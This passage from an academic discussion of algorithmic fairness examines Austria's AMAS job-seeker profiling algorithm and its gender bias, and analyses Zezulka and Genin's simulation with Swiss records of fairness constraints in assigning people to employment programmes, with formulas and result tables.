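Austria's employment service planned to use an algorithm called AMAS to sort job seekers by their predicted chances of finding work. The service would have given the most support to people with medium prospects and less to those with high or low prospects. Supporters argued that expensive programmes do little for people who will find a job anyway or who are unlikely to find one at all. Zezulka and Genin object that a prediction of unemployment is not an estimate of how much a programme would help.

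The model included a feature for care obligations that lowered women's predicted chances but never men's. Its defenders said that this reflected the "harsh reality" of who does the caring. A mother and a father with identical records and care obligations would therefore have received different predictions.

Employees were to confirm or correct each prediction. According to *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), the service ran a short pilot in autumn 2018 but never used the system live. Zhou reports that the data protection authority stopped it and that a court later overturned its decision, but by then the data had been destroyed. It is therefore unknown whether employees would have corrected unequal predictions or acted on them.

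*Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) was the first empirical evaluation of the model's fairness, using records of young job seekers in Vienna. The model put more than 30% of them in the wrong group. It also tended to wrongly place women in the group with high chances, which would not have received priority for support.

This is consistent with the complaint that the model marked women down, because a model can give women lower predictions than men and still overestimate women's chances. Because Austria planned to concentrate support on the middle group, a woman could lose support if her prediction was too low or too high.

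Most of the corrections that Achterhold and colleagues tried made the model fairer without making it less accurate, which is encouraging for fairness methods. But making errors equally common among men and women does not make the predictions good enough to use, because a model no more accurate than before would still misclassify nearly a third of job seekers.

### Equal predictions and the gender gap in Switzerland

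In their simulation with Swiss records, mentioned earlier, Zezulka and Genin define long-term unemployment as 12 months without work after the start of a programme. To forecast the rate in group $s$ under a new rule, they combine old records with the new assignments:

$$P_{\text{new}}(Y \mid s) = \sum_{x,d} P_{\text{old}}(Y \mid s,x,d)\; P_{\text{old}}(x \mid s)\; P_{\text{new}}(d \mid s,x).$$

An office could forecast the effects of a tree learned from aligned features by entering the tree's assignments as the last term of the same formula. The formula assumes that the mix of job seekers does not change and that each programme stays equally effective for people with given features, however many attend.

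The simulation had four steps, applied to 32,148 people whose records had not been used to train the risk model:

1. Estimate how each programme would affect each person's risk of long-term unemployment.
2. Predict each person's risk with or without a fairness constraint. One constraint was statistical parity. The other was equal opportunity in yet another sense, which requires the model to identify the same share of men and women who become long-term unemployed.
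3. Put people in order of priority. One version follows practice in Flanders and starts with those at highest risk. The other follows the Austrian plan and starts with the middle 40%.
4. Assign people in that order, either to the available programme with the largest estimated benefit for them or to a random one.

The next table shows long-term unemployment with the Flemish order and the best available programme for each person. Its constrained predictions approximately satisfy equal opportunity.

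| | Women | Men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed in the records | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 |
| Existing places, no constraint | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| Existing places, constrained predictions | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Five times as many places, no constraint | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Five times as many places, constrained predictions | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

Women were at higher risk, so assignment based on the unconstrained predictions gave them more places in effective programmes. The constraints made women's predicted risks more like men's, and the two sexes then received roughly equal numbers of places. Both benefited by similar amounts, so the original gap in risk remained. Statistical parity had a similar effect, and the same kind of pattern appeared between citizens and foreigners.

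The result is directly relevant to action fairness because it came from more equal access to programmes, although Zezulka and Genin applied the constraints to predictions and did not test feature alignment. If one group starts out behind and a programme helps both groups by about the same amount, equal treatment rates will leave the gap roughly unchanged.

The simulation also does not support the Austrian argument about efficiency. The Flemish and Austrian orders produced the same overall rate of long-term unemployment, 38.6% with existing places and 34.6% with five times as many. The Austrian order left slightly larger gender gaps, of 3.4 and 1.2 points.

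Choosing the best programme for each person mattered more than the order. Compared with random assignment, it lowered overall long-term unemployment by about 1.5 points with existing places and 3.7 points with five times as many. These gains are probably overestimated, since the simulation used the same estimated effects to choose programmes and calculate the results. Zezulka and Genin did not account for uncertainty in the estimated effects, so the difference between gaps of 3.2 and 4.1 points may be less certain than it looks. The difference between 0.9 and 3.0 points is larger.

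### Adding outcome goals to aligned features

Supporters of alignment can reply that it restricts only the features a rule may use. An office remains free to choose what the rule should maximise, so it can align the features first and then add a goal for outcomes:

$$\max_{\pi}\; V(\pi) - \lambda \max_{s,s'} \bigl|V_s(\pi) - V_{s'}(\pi)\bigr|, \qquad \pi \text{ uses only } \tilde A.$$

FairPol has this structure because its second stage can maximise the average outcome, penalise the gap between groups or maximise the worst-off group's outcome. The method guarantees equal treatment rates only if the features are jointly independent of the group.

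The change is harder to make for a policy tree. The gap between groups is not a sum over individuals, so the standard search can't split it between branches. An office could instead multiply the worse-off group's scores by a weight, run the usual search, and repeat this with several weights to compare the results for each group. It would have to use the original scores, because aligned scores have the same distribution in every group and would hide the gap the office wants to reduce.

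The combination can help the worse-off group, but alignment limits how much. In a variant of the earlier example with limited places, a course adds four months of work for the lower-earning half of men, two months for the higher-earning half of women, and nothing for anyone else. There are as many men as women, and the course has places for half of the total.

| Rule | Average gain for men | Average gain for women |
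|---|---|---|
| Aligned earnings, highest total gain | 2 months | 0 |
| Aligned earnings, max-min fair | 0.67 months | 0.67 months |
| Equal rates, separate choice of ranks for each group | 2 months | 1 month |

The max-min rule gives a third of the places to people in the lower half of their group and the rest to people in the upper half. Women gain and men lose compared with the first rule. The third rule is better for both groups and also has equal rates, but it has to select men and women from different ranks, which alignment does not allow.

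Neither of the last two rules can give women more than an equal share of places. In the Swiss simulation, the gender gap narrowed because women got a larger share of effective places. An office that wants to close a gap this way has to accept unequal treatment rates, because changing the objective while keeping action fairness will not be enough.
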